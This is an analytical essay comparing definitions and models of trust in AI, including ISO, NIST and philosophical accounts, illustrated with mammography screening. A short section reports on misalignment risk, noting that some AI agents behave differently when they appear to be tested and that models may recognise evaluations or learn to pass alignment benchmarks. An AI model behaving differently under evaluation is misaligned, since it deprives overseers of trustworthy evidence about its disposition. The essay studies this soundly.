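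Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust is to change the AI and check whether people's trust changes with it. The result can depend on timing. Suppose a radiologist trusts an AI because it did well in a trial, and someone secretly makes it worse afterwards. Her trust may not change until the missed cancers are discovered, perhaps years later, so a quick test would suggest that her trust was unwarranted. But if the AI had been worse before the trial, it would have done worse in it and she would have trusted it less. Under the definition, her trust is warranted because the AI's ability caused it.

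The test also needs a task with real stakes, because asking people whether they trust an AI with a trivial task reveals little about trust. Jacovi and colleagues looked at seven collections of language tasks that researchers use to study explanations, and judged that only two or three involved enough effort and potential harm for questions about trust to be meaningful.

### Where the terms match

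The ISO definition and the contract model have similar parts, but only one pair fits closely.

| ISO definition | Contract model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder | The human who trusts | A stakeholder need not depend on the system or accept any risk |
| Expectation | Contract | An expectation may be a mere prediction or hope |
| Ability | Capability of keeping the contract | Little; neither sets a permitted rate of failure |
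| Verifiable | Warranted | One concerns available evidence, the other what causes a person's trust |
| No equivalent | Accepting vulnerability | ISO's definition can apply when nobody trusts the system |

The ISO definition has no equivalent for vulnerability, but a definition of trustworthiness does not need one, because a system can deserve trust before anyone depends on it. The contract model also defines trustworthiness without vulnerability.

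The difference between an expectation and a contract is more serious. Jacovi and colleagues chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. An expectation without a promise gives no grounds for complaint, as with Hawley's colleague and the lunch. TR 24028 defines 49 terms but not "expectation", so it is unclear whether the word covers what people predict, what they want or what the provider owes them.

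If predictions count as expectations, a provider could make its AI trustworthy by lowering them. TR 24028 sensibly recommends managing expectations by being clear about what a system can do. But under the definition, an AI that finds half of all cancers would become trustworthy once everyone expected it to find only half. A contract can also promise too little, but a hospital can at least see what the provider promised and refuse to buy.

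Verifiable performance and warranted trust can each exist without the other. A well-documented trial makes an AI's performance verifiable, but a radiologist's trust is unwarranted if she bases it only on the AI's polished screens. Another radiologist might have learned from years of follow-up which of the AI's flags to believe. Her trust is warranted, but if she kept no records, an inspector would have nothing to examine.

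Liao and Sundar explain that such gaps are common because people cannot observe a system's trustworthiness directly, so they judge it from cues, often using mental shortcuts. In a survey about websites that they cite, the 2,500 respondents mentioned the look of the design more often than any other cue. One remedy they propose is that the industry favour cues that are expensive to produce and so harder for a dishonest provider to fake. A large independent trial would be such a cue, though it would help only if radiologists took notice of it.

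ISO's definition also applies to organisations, whereas Jacovi and colleagues treat trust in an AI's developer as trust between people and leave it out of their model. A hospital can use the model to ask whether the software will find cancers, but not whether the provider will report its failures.

Even where its terms fit the model, ISO's definition doesn't state a contract. Someone translating it into the model would have to decide who is trusting and what they expect, because the text specifies neither, so the definition alone does not match the model. The model also leaves the contract, C, blank, but Jacovi and colleagues insist that people make it explicit before they discuss trust.

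### A doctor and a patient who expect different things

Suppose a mammography AI misses 8 of every 100 cancers and displays only a score. The doctor expects it to miss no more than 10, so it meets the doctor's expectation. A patient who has to return for more tests because of the AI expects to learn what it found suspicious, but the score doesn't show this, so the AI doesn't meet her expectation. A rival product marks the suspicious area and describes it in plain language but misses 20 of every 100 cancers, so it meets the patient's expectation but not the doctor's.

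ISO's definition does not settle which product is trustworthy. Neither qualifies if a system must meet every stakeholder's expectations, but both do if meeting one stakeholder's expectations is enough. Requiring every stakeholder's agreement would also be impractical. ISO counts as a stakeholder anyone who can affect a decision, is affected by it or believes they are, which could include a competitor that loses sales.

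TR 24028 acknowledges that stakeholders with different values can disagree about what makes an AI trustworthy, but it has no rule for choosing between them. The contract model avoids the contradiction by defining trustworthiness relative to a contract. The first product is trustworthy under the doctor's contract but not under the patient's, so the doctor's trust and the patient's distrust can both be warranted. But a hospital that can buy only one product still has to decide whose contract matters more.

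The patient's expectation also needs to be more specific. The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of TR 24028 distinguishes three kinds of explanation, which cover how a system reached a result, why the result is likely to be true, and what justifies acting on it. The patient might want to know which part of her mammogram raised the score, why such a pattern suggests cancer, or why that justifies calling her back. If the AI displays only a score, her doctor could answer the last two questions in general terms, but not the first. If she wanted only a reason for the recall, the screening service could meet her expectation even though the software does not.

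### What "verifiable" adds

TR 24028 distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms with objective evidence that a system fulfils specified requirements, meaning that it "was built right". Validation confirms that the system fulfils the requirements for a particular use, and so that it was the right system to build. ISO/IEC 22989, as quoted by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3, cautions that verification "only provides assurance that a product conforms to its specification."

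Both kinds of checking start from requirements, so an expectation must first be rewritten as a requirement. If the doctor expects "few missed cancers" and the AI misses 8 in 100, an inspector can't say whether it has passed. The inspector can if the hospital writes "no more than 10 in 100, counting cancers found within 39 months". The word "verifiable" means someone must do this rewriting, so a provider can't call its AI trustworthy merely because patients feel comfortable with it. But the word doesn't specify what the requirement should be.

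A hospital can also write the wrong requirement. It might require the AI to find 90% of the cancers that screening catches, when the doctor also cares about cancers that appear later. Google's AI would pass verification, although it found only about half of the cancers when the researchers included the later ones. Validation should reveal the mistake, but only if someone has written down that the intended use includes finding the later cancers.

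Even a good requirement can be hard to check. TR 24028 describes an "oracle problem", which is that it can be hard to tell whether an individual test has met its success criteria. In screening, for example, an image that looks healthy to everyone may turn out to show an early cancer. The report suggests using panels of experts but notes that they may disagree. It also suggests comparing an AI with human performance, but leaves the pass mark to whoever runs the comparison.

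The patient's expectation is even harder to verify. TR 24028 lists some ways to measure the quality of an explanation. Similar images should produce similar explanations. If a feature starts to have more effect on the AI's result, the explanation should not rate it as less important. And removing the features rated most important should change the result sharply. An explanation could pass all these tests and still mean nothing to the patient, because none of them involves asking her.

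## Trust as beliefs about ability and willingness

Jacovi's contract model covers whether an AI is capable of keeping its contract. That is not enough when the trustee is a company, because a provider can be able to report a fault in its mammography AI and still choose not to. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, treat ability and willingness separately. They set out which beliefs a trustor needs, how to combine them into a degree of trust, and when that degree justifies depending on someone.

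### From a goal to a decision

The theory starts with something the trustor wants. A doctor who did not care about finding cancers could predict what the AI would do but could not trust it, because nothing she wanted would depend on it. Castelfranchi and Falcone conclude that only an agent with goals and beliefs can trust. The trustee need not have either, although their paper discusses only trustees that do.

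Suppose a hospital wants to hear about any fault in its AI within a week, and is deciding whether to depend on the provider for this. It would need four main beliefs:

- **Competence:** the provider can find faults and has a way of warning hospitals.
- **Disposition:** the provider will in fact send the warning.
- **Dependence:** the hospital needs the provider's warnings, or at least does better with them than without them.
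- **Fulfilment:** the hospital will hear about faults in time, thanks to the provider.

Because people run the provider, the hospital's belief about its disposition depends on other beliefs. The hospital must think that the provider intends to warn it and will stick to that intention when a warning would reduce sales. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that the trustee must believe in its own ability, since it is hard to trust someone who doesn't trust themselves.

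They then calculate a degree of trust between 0 and 1 by multiplying the trustor's confidence in three things:

**degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness**

Opportunity covers circumstances outside the trustee, such as whether hospitals send back the data that would reveal a fault. Willingness is in turn the product of intention and persistence. If the hospital's confidence is 0.9 for opportunity, 0.95 for ability, 0.8 for intention and 0.75 for persistence, its degree of trust is the product of all four, which is only about 0.51 even though it is fairly confident of each part.

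The multiplication assumes that the parts are independent. Castelfranchi and Falcone state this assumption, but it is doubtful here. A provider that does not intend to report faults may also spend little on finding them. Ability and willingness would then tend to occur together, and the true chance of a warning would be higher than the product.

Ability and willingness matter separately, even when the overall score is the same. A provider with 0.9 for ability and 0.6 for willingness gets the same score as one with 0.6 for ability and 0.9 for willingness. The hospital should write penalties for silence into its contract with the first provider. Penalties would achieve little with the second, so the hospital should ask for better fault detection instead. Castelfranchi and Falcone use this kind of case against economists who treat trust as only a probability. They agree with one of them, Oliver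 Williamson, that the word "trust" would be redundant if trust were only a number. But they point out that a father worried about the boy accompanying his daughter asks about the boy's character and education, not about the probability of an assault.

Trust comes in degrees, but the hospital must either depend on the provider or not. In the theory, the hospital compares its degree of trust with the risk. It may also set a limit on acceptable damage, which rules out any option whose worst result is too bad, however unlikely. Two hospitals with the same degree of trust can therefore decide differently. A hospital that tests the AI every month could tolerate a late warning that would be unacceptable to one that does no testing.

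The theory also distinguishes two mistakes that people tend to describe simply as trusting too much. A hospital can overestimate the provider, or it can judge the provider correctly and still accept too much risk. Better information about the provider would correct only the first mistake.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed a different set of beliefs in 1995. Singh and Mayer restate the model and apply it to AI in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*. In this model, trust is the trustor's willingness to be vulnerable to the trustee for a particular task. It depends on how the trustor perceives three factors. Ability is how good the trustee is at the task, benevolence is how far it will look after the trustor's interests, and integrity is how consistently it follows values that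 the trustor accepts.

Ability means much the same in both theories. Benevolence and integrity are two reasons a trustee might be willing. A provider may report faults because it cares about the hospital's patients or because it keeps its word. Fear of a fine would also count towards willingness in Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula, but it is neither benevolence nor integrity.

Singh and Mayer use the example of a bank whose AI favours married people in mortgage decisions to show that someone can rate the same AI differently on benevolence and integrity. A married couple could rate it high on benevolence because it helps people like them, but low on integrity because they think the favouritism is unfair.

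In this model, trustworthiness is the trustor's evaluation of the trustee, whereas policy texts treat it as a fact about the trustee. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) mentions a woman who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients may well have rated her highly on all three factors. A policy requirement can therefore give a trustor grounds to rate a trustee highly, but the trustor still has to make that evaluation.

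The wording of the definition also affects what counts as trust. Singh and Mayer describe trust as applying when the trustor cannot monitor or control the trustee. The classical definition that Huang and colleagues take from organisation theory applies "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that party". A hospital whose doctors check every image could trust its AI under the classical wording, but not under Singh and Mayer's.

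Singh and Mayer judge benevolence by assessing an AI together with the organisation that uses it, because the organisation's aims shape what the AI does to people. The benevolence of a mammography AI would then depend partly on whether the hospital chose the AI's threshold to protect patients or to save money on follow-up tests.

### A version that a computer can check

Several logicians have formalized Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory. *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, by Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini, presents a logic that covers the trustee's opportunity, ability and willingness, and distinguishes distrust from a lack of trust. Huang and colleagues also wanted numbers and automatic checking, which they found missing from earlier logical versions. Their logic, PRTL* (probabilistic rational temporal logic), extends a logic for statements such as "with probability 0.99, the machine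 will eventually finish its task".

To use PRTL*, someone must first describe the situation as a game by listing the agents, the states they can be in, the actions they can take, and the probability that each combination of actions leads to each next state. Each agent also has goals and an intention, and assigns probabilities to those of the others. An agent's beliefs follow from these probabilities and from what it has observed.

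PRTL* turns competence, disposition and dependence into operators, each defined through these probabilistic beliefs, and leaves out fulfilment.

Huang and colleagues illustrate their methods with Alice, who has $10, and Bob, who has $5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he can turn the combined $15 into $40, and then either share it equally or keep it all. Bob is able to share whatever his character, so Alice can be sure of his competence. His disposition depends on which of two strategies he follows, always sharing or always keeping. If Alice thinks there is a 70% chance that he always shares, then she trusts his disposition to share with probability at least 0.6, but not with probability at least 0.8.

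In simplified notation, a formula for the hospital and its provider could be:

**eventually Disposition(hospital, provider, ≥ 0.9) [fault found → next: hospital warned]**

The formula means that at some point the hospital will believe, with probability at least 0.9, that the provider is willing to act so that, if it finds a fault, it warns the hospital in the next step. If each step of the model lasts a week, the deadline for the warning is the following week. Replacing "Disposition" with "Competence" makes the belief about whether the provider could give such a warning.

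PRTL* is precise, but its general checking problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can settle every formula for every model. Beliefs in PRTL* depend on everything that has happened so far, so the number of situations to consider grows without end. Huang and colleagues identify restrictions on the formulas and models that make the problem decidable, and narrower ones that make it tractable, meaning a computer can solve it in a reasonable time. A hospital would have to fit its question within those restrictions.

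It would also have to supply the numbers. If it assumes that the provider is almost certainly honest, the computer will correctly report that the hospital should trust the provider, because that follows from the assumption. Such a check can expose a gap in reasoning about trust, but evidence about the provider has to come from elsewhere.

Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) used a looser method in *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, giving language models a description of Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory and five conversations between a professor and a prospective PhD student. OpenAI's GPT-4o described trust growing as the student improved and weakening after he missed a deadline. It also wrongly described the professor as having given advice about methods. Far stronger models exist now, but they still only interpret a conversation, whereas a PRTL* check proves that a conclusion follows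 from stated assumptions.

### Where the policy lists fit

The EU's seven requirements and NIST's seven characteristics can be compared with the Mayer model by asking which perception each one would support.

| Factor | EU requirements | NIST characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Benevolence | Societal and environmental well-being, loosely | None |
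| Integrity | Privacy and data governance; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Privacy-enhanced; fair, with harmful bias managed |
| None of these | Human agency and oversight; transparency; accountability | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |

The entries for ability fit best. An AI that is accurate and hard to tamper with is better at its task, and a hospital can test both properties. Fairness is harder to place. If a mammography AI misses more cancers in one ethnic group because its developers had few images from that group, the AI lacks ability. If the provider knows about the gap and sells the AI for those patients anyway, the provider lacks integrity. Measuring the gap won't reveal which is the case.

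Benevolence has the weakest support. Singh and Mayer define it as care for the trustor and people like the trustor, while the EU requirement concerns benefits to all human beings. An AI could benefit society by shortening waiting lists and still serve a particular patient badly.

Transparency doesn't belong under a single factor because it provides evidence about all three. Singh and Mayer's scorecard shows this by pairing each of ability, benevolence and integrity with four terms from the US National Science Foundation, including transparency. For a bank's AI, the ability question is whether it can explain a decision in a way people understand. The benevolence question is whether the explanation helps the applicant, and the integrity question is whether it is clear and complete. A bank could pass the ability question by giving applicants a simple explanation that leaves out the real reason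 for a refusal.

Human oversight by a doctor who can overrule the AI makes screening safer without improving the AI. Castelfranchi and Falcone count such safeguards as part of external trust, the trustor's trust in the circumstances, and note that safer circumstances reduce the trust a trustor needs in the trustee. Strict oversight could therefore let a hospital use an AI that it does not fully trust. The EU list nevertheless includes oversight among the requirements of trustworthy AI, alongside the properties that would make oversight less necessary.

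Neither list includes the trustor's goal. The AI Act's "intended purpose" resembles a goal, but it is the provider's description of the product. A patient may want to avoid an unnecessary biopsy as much as she wants to find a cancer, and an AI that suits the provider's purpose may not meet both of her goals.

The policy lists also omit dependence. A hospital with plenty of experienced radiologists may not need an AI that meets all seven requirements, while one that can't fill its vacancies may do better with a mediocre AI than with no second reader. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, comparing the AI with the alternatives is part of deciding to trust. A reader of the policy lists would have to add this comparison, the goal, and the required levels of ability and willingness, so neither list matches the theory under the rule against adding values.

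### Whether software can be willing

People can easily attribute ability to software, but not willingness. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) compares three accounts of trust to argue that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it.

| Account | What makes the trustee act | Can AI satisfy it, according to Ryan? |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | The motive doesn't matter; the trustor only predicts | Yes, but this is reliance |
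| Affective | Goodwill towards the trustor | No, because AI feels nothing |
| Normative | A commitment that the trustee can be blamed for breaking | No, because AI cannot bear moral responsibility |

In all three accounts, the trustor must feel confident in the trustee, believe it is competent and be vulnerable to its actions. AI can meet these conditions. But Ryan holds that trust also involves the possibility of betrayal, and that a computer can disappoint its user, as an alarm clock can, but cannot betray them.

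To show why prediction is not enough, he uses the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats women on his staff well only because he fears legal penalties. The women can rely on him, but he is not trustworthy. By this standard, the AI Act's fines would make providers reliable at best. The distinction matters to a hospital because a provider that reports faults only for fear of a fine may stop if nobody enforces the rules, whereas one that feels committed to its customers would probably keep reporting them.

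Like Stix, Ryan worries that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from people. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the EU's expert group, also criticized the phrase, writing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Freiman (2022), who took the title of *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* from Metzinger, surveys several such critics but expects people to keep using the phrase.

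One reply appeals to ordinary speech. People say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one that hasn't passed a safety test. *Trustworthy AI: responses to commentators* (2024) argues that anyone who makes betrayal essential to trust has to explain why these people are mistaken. Durán and Pozzi answer that people use "trust" figuratively when they talk about cars and lamps. Ordinary speech therefore doesn't settle the dispute, since both sides can account for it.

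The philosophers Simion and Kelp offer a fuller alternative, in which a person or thing is trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to fulfil its obligations. *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) explains that an AI's obligations come from two kinds of function. Its design function is what its designers intended it to do. Its etiological function comes from a history of success, just as hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept earlier animals alive. On this view, goodwill can increase trustworthiness but is not necessary for it.

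The second kind of function covers bad design. A diagnostic AI whose designers deliberately left out a common type of tumour would work exactly as they intended. But hospitals use diagnostic AI to find tumours, so it would fail to meet the obligation that comes with being a diagnostic AI. The account also gives a reason to include a property in a policy list. A credit-scoring AI may owe people explanations because they need to know how to improve their chances of getting credit, while a tumour detector may owe patients less explanation and more accuracy.

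However, an AI can have a history of success for the wrong reasons. If hospitals kept buying a mammography AI because its false alarms led to paid follow-up tests, its survival would be due more to that revenue than to finding cancers. Someone would have to decide which of its effects counted as its function. A completely new kind of AI has no such history, so its obligations would depend on its designers' intentions, the standard that the account was meant to improve on.

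A further reply starts from the philosopher Karen Jones's account, in which a trustworthy person must be competent and must respond to the fact that someone is counting on them. The second condition is needed because a competent person may choose not to act, as when a skilled surgeon doesn't bother to turn up. If a machine cannot make that choice, the condition is unnecessary for machines, and it is circular to argue that they are untrustworthy because they fail it. Without the condition, a trustworthy AI is one that is reliably competent, meaning that it is accurate in usual conditions and stays accurate when conditions change. The AI in the Swiss mammography study could meet this definition for a hospital with Siemens machines and fail it for one that also used Philips machines.

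Ryan could answer that this is just a good definition of reliability. For a mammography AI, the disagreement is then largely about which word to use, because both sides would run the same tests on the software and could hold the provider responsible for its behaviour. The AI Act also weakens his worry about responsibility, because it calls AI trustworthy and still puts the duties and fines on companies. But he is right that someone has to be responsible for willingness. If the software has no will of its own, the hospital has to ask about the willingness of the people who sell and update it.

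The revised definition depends on the premise that machines cannot hold back. That assumption is safe for software that only scores images, but less safe for AI agents that plan their own actions, since some of these agents behave differently when they appear to be under test. An agent's behaviour can depart from its ability even if it has no feelings and deserves no blame. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, a trustor then needs a belief about the agent's disposition as well as its competence.

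### When low risk comes from low ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how hard that belief can be to justify. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the report in August 2026. One section covers misalignment, which is the tendency of an AI to act against what its developers intend. Its claims correspond closely to the three parts of Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula, applied to causing harm instead of doing a task:

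- **Ability:** the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
- **Willingness:** severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that Anthropic has not noticed, is very unlikely.
- **Opportunity:** monitoring and other safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examined these claims in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to the safeguards and to Anthropic's training of the models to behave well, and found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

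METR's review was fairly light. It used only Anthropic's internal report, and METR did not test the models for it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions when Anthropic reviewed the text. The veto is unlikely to have produced the finding that Anthropic's evidence on misalignment was inadequate, because a company would have little reason to ask for such a finding.

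Because the risk is a product of ability and willingness, it can be low even when willingness is unknown. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being able to cause some catastrophe. The risk is then at most 2%, whatever the model's disposition. If a later model has an 80% chance of being able to, the upper limit rises to 80%, and the risk depends almost entirely on the model's disposition and the safeguards. A finding of limited ability therefore stops applying as models improve. It also gives no reason to expect a model to refrain from harm that it could cause.

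The same formula exposes a weakness in the policy lists. More ability raises a hospital's degree of trust when it wants a task done, but when the concern is deliberate harm, more ability raises the risk unless willingness to cause harm is low. NIST's three ability-related characteristics would count in favour of a more capable model in the first case, but would not show whether its capability was a benefit or a danger in the second.

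Measuring willingness directly would fill the gap, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether models behave as intended, but Cotra points out that training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests. Anthropic also lists as a limitation the possibility that its models recognise evaluations more often than it believes. A good score could therefore come from a well-disposed model or from one that recognised it was being tested.

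## The equation for user trust that NIST withdrew

Castelfranchi and Falcone calculated trust from what someone believes about a trustee. In *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft published by NIST, Stanton and Jensen (2021) calculated it largely from a list of characteristics such as accuracy and privacy, much like the lists in policy texts. They argued that an AI could meet all its technical requirements and still go unused, because the user decides whether to trust it. They therefore wrote an equation for the user's trust and illustrated it with the examples of a doctor and a student.

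### A draft without a final version

NIST released the draft, NISTIR 8332, in March 2021 and invited comments until 30 July, promising to consider every comment before publishing a final version. In a news release that May, NIST quoted Stanton, a psychologist at the agency, asking what research could provide "experimental validation of these ideas". The proposed equation was based on earlier studies of trust, and nobody had yet tested it.

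NIST withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023. In its notice, it gave no reason and named no replacement. Later that month it released the AI Risk Management Framework, which lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, compared with nine in the draft. NIST may have wanted to avoid having two lists in circulation, but that is a guess based on the timing.

NIST continued to work on measuring trust after it withdrew the equation. It calls the withdrawn project "foundational work" for later research, which NIST's *Human-Centered SI* describes. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which replaced "AI" on the page after an executive order of September 2026.) In that research, federal employees and members of the public imagined using AI in various situations and filled in existing questionnaires about trust in automation. Their answers mostly fitted theories of trust. In a questionnaire, people report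 how much they trust a system, whereas the equation was meant to calculate their trust from facts about the person, the system and the situation.

### How the equation works

The equation gives the trust T that a user u has in a system s in a context a:

**T(u, s, a) = UTP(u) × PST(u, s, a)**

**PST(u, s, a) = UX × PTT**

**PTT = the sum of p(c) × s(c) over nine characteristics c**

**p(c) = q(c) ÷ the sum of all nine q values**

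**s(c) = m(c) ÷ r(a)**

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| UTP | User trust potential | The user's general tendency to trust AI, from 0 to 1 |
| PST | Perceived system trustworthiness | How far the user sees this system as trustworthy in this context |
| UX | User experience | How usable the system is, from 0 to 1 |
| PTT | Perceived technical trustworthiness | The user's overall judgement of the nine characteristics |
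| q(c) | Rating | How much characteristic c matters to the user here, from 1 to 10 |
| p(c) | Pertinence | That rating as a share of all the user's ratings |
| m(c) | Measured value | How well the system does on characteristic c, as a percentage |
| r(a) | Risk | How risky the context is, from 1 to 10 |
| s(c) | Sufficiency | Whether the measured value is good enough for the risk |

The nine characteristics are accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy.

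The equation includes user trust potential because people can react differently to the same machine. Stanton and Jensen borrow an example from the researcher Bonnie Muir, who pointed out that some people used cash machines and others avoided them, although the machines were identical, so the difference had to come from the people. Age, personality, culture and experience with other AI might all contribute.

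Stanton and Jensen multiply the main parts only "for illustrative purposes". Multiplying treats the parts as independent, but they concede that people inclined to trust AI may also see any given system as more trustworthy. They end with seven open questions, including how to rate risk and what scale to use for sufficiency. Without those answers, nobody could use the equation to measure a real person's trust.

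### A doctor and a student

The draft's first example is a 56-year-old doctor who receives diagnoses from an AI in a critical care unit. The second is a 26-year-old student whose AI recommends music. Stanton and Jensen made up the ratings and the measured values in both examples.

| Characteristic | Doctor's rating | Medical AI's value | Student's rating | Music AI's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
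| Accuracy | 9 | 90% | 9 | 90% |
| Reliability | 9 | 95% | 9 | 95% |
| Resiliency | 9 | 85% | 9 | 85% |
| Objectivity | 3 | 100% | 3 | 0% |
| Security | 3 | 99% | 3 | 30% |
| Explainability | 10 | 75% | 2 | 2% |
| Safety | 10 | 85% | 2 | 5% |
| Accountability | 10 | 0% | 2 | 0% |
| Privacy | 2 | 80% | 5 | 0% |
| **Risk** | | **10** | | **2** |
| **PTT** | | **0.074** | | **0.288** |

For the doctor, accuracy is rated 9 and all the ratings total 65, so accuracy's pertinence is 9/65, or about 0.138. Its sufficiency is 90% divided by 10, or 0.09. Multiplying the two gives accuracy's contribution, about 0.012. The draft calculates this for accuracy alone and never adds up the nine characteristics. The totals in the last row come from completing that sum.

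The draft also gets the doctor's pertinence values wrong. It gives 9/65 as 0.1238 and assigns the two characteristics rated 3 a pertinence of 0.07, when 3/65 is about 0.046. The errors nearly cancel out, so using the draft's figures changes the total only from 0.074 to 0.073.

Neither total is a final value for T, because Stanton and Jensen describe the doctor and the student but don't assign them numbers for trust potential or user experience. Each of those numbers can be at most 1, so the doctor's trust can be at most 0.074. T is supposed to represent the likelihood that the user will trust the system, although Stanton and Jensen warn in the draft against reading it as a literal probability.

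### What dividing by risk does

All nine values are divided by the same risk, so PTT equals the system's weighted average divided by that risk. The medical AI averages 74% and the music AI 58%. The medical AI therefore does better on the things its user cares about, but its PTT is about a quarter of the music AI's.

At a risk of 10, even an AI rated 100% on every characteristic would score only 0.1. A perfect medical AI would rank far below the draft's music recommender, which has no accountability, privacy or objectivity. This maximum also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If risk ran from 1 to 5, the critical care unit would be rated 5 and the maximum would be 0.2.

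People need more assurance when more is at stake, but their trust doesn't have to be low. Someone can be almost certain that a surgeon will succeed and still regard the operation as dangerous. The Mayer model keeps trust and risk separate, so that a person acts if their trust outweighs the risk they see. Stanton and Jensen describe that distinction approvingly but then combine trust and risk in one number.

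The equation works better for comparing two products for the same job. If a hospital is choosing between two mammography AIs, the risk is the same for both and doesn't affect which one ranks higher. But the equation then only compares weighted averages, so the result depends on the weights.

### Offsetting one failure with another success

The doctor gives accountability the highest possible rating because she will have to take full responsibility for the diagnosis. The medical AI gets 0% for accountability, but full marks would raise its overall score only from 0.074 to 0.089. An AI with 50% for accountability and 35% for safety would get the same overall score as the one in the draft, which has 0% and 85%.

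The equation does not require even accuracy. If the medical AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero, its score would still be 0.061. In the Swiss mammography study, the AI's detection rate was about 25 percentage points lower on Philips machines than on Siemens machines. A drop in accuracy of that size would lower the medical AI's score by only about 0.003.

This happens because the equation adds the characteristics together. Castelfranchi and Falcone multiply ability by willingness, so a trustee with no ability gets no trust. An equation could also set a minimum for each characteristic, so that good security couldn't make up for inadequate accuracy.

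User experience, by contrast, multiplies the total. If better screens raised UX from 0.4 to 0.8, the doctor's trust would double. Improving the AI could not double it, because at risk 10 the technical score can rise only from 0.074 to 0.1. This may be a realistic description of people, since users often judge a system by its appearance. But it would be a poor guide for a provider that wanted to deserve their trust, because better screens could raise the trust score more than missing fewer cancers would.

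The equation also has no separate term for distrust, although Stanton and Jensen devote several pages to its benefits. In an experiment they describe, people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. Most people guess "add two" and test only sequences that fit, so they miss the real rule, which is any increasing series. People primed to feel distrust were more likely to test sequences that broke the rule they had guessed. A radiologist who somewhat distrusts an AI might likewise look harder for a cancer it has missed. In the equation, her distrust could appear only as a lower T, which would look the same as ignorance or indifference.

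### The missing patient

The draft's medical example includes a doctor, an AI and a critical care unit but leaves out the patient, an omission the Future of Life Institute objected to. Its *AI User Trust Comments* (2021) distinguish a student who chooses music for himself from a doctor who uses an AI on someone else's behalf. Patients differ in how much they trust their doctors, whatever the doctor thinks of the AI. The institute suggested that user trust potential should take both the doctor and the patient into account.

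That would still leave one number for two people who may disagree. A doctor might trust a mammography AI because it rarely misses cancers, while her patient distrusts it because it can't explain a recall. An average of their trust scores would describe neither person. It would be simpler to calculate a separate T for the patient, using her own ratings and view of the risk, but she may never have seen the AI or any of its measured values.

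The Future of Life Institute also proposed adding loyalty, meaning how far an AI serves a particular party's goals and interests. A medical AI loyal to the hospital might keep costs down, and one loyal to the doctor might protect her from being sued. The institute wanted a medical AI to be loyal to the patient. Such loyalty resembles benevolence in the Mayer model. None of NIST's later characteristics covers benevolence.

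But adding loyalty to the list would not have protected the patient much. If the doctor rated loyalty 10 and the AI scored 0% on it, the total would fall only from 0.074 to 0.064.

### Whether trust follows the facts

The equation is meant to describe how much a user will trust a system, which can differ from how much they should. Stanton and Jensen write that a system's actual trustworthiness influences trust only as far as the user perceives it. Yet the formula uses the measured value of each characteristic, as if the user knew it. If the doctor believes that an AI with 90% accuracy is right 99% of the time, the formula still uses 90%, because it has no term for her estimate of the accuracy.

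Researchers call trust calibrated when a person's view of a system matches how well it performs. Peters and Visser describe two failures of calibration. Overtrust leads people to follow an AI when it is wrong, and disuse means ignoring it when it is right. Increasing people's trust helps with disuse but not with overtrust. To avoid overtrust, people need to recognise reasons not to rely on the AI. Checking calibration requires measuring both the person's trust and the system's performance, so a single number such as T is not enough.

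Soon after the draft appeared, VentureBeat (2021) pointed to evidence that people's perceptions can be wrong. The computer scientists Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani had built explanations to hide an AI's use of forbidden information such as race. The explanations mentioned postcodes, which can reveal much the same thing, and persuaded users to trust the system. In an IBM experiment, people who saw an AI's confidence score for each prediction trusted it more but made no better decisions.

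A certification label might help by telling users what an auditor found. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the population by age and gender. Each chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, learned about a real Swiss label for digital services, and then rated the same AI again, assuming it had the label.

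| Use of AI | Trust without label | Trust with label | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| Low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |

Higher stakes also seem to reduce trust much less than NIST's equation implies. Without the label, trust in the high-stakes uses was about three-quarters of trust in the low-stakes ones. The equation divides by risk, so going from risk 2 to risk 10 would cut trust by four-fifths if nothing else changed. This comparison is rough, because the respondents did not rate risk on NIST's scale and the systems differed in other ways.

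The survey is weaker evidence that labels work in practice. The same people rated the AI before and after being introduced to the label, so they could easily guess what the researchers were looking for. No comparison group rated the AI twice without a label. The AI was also imaginary, so nobody could tell whether the extra trust was deserved.

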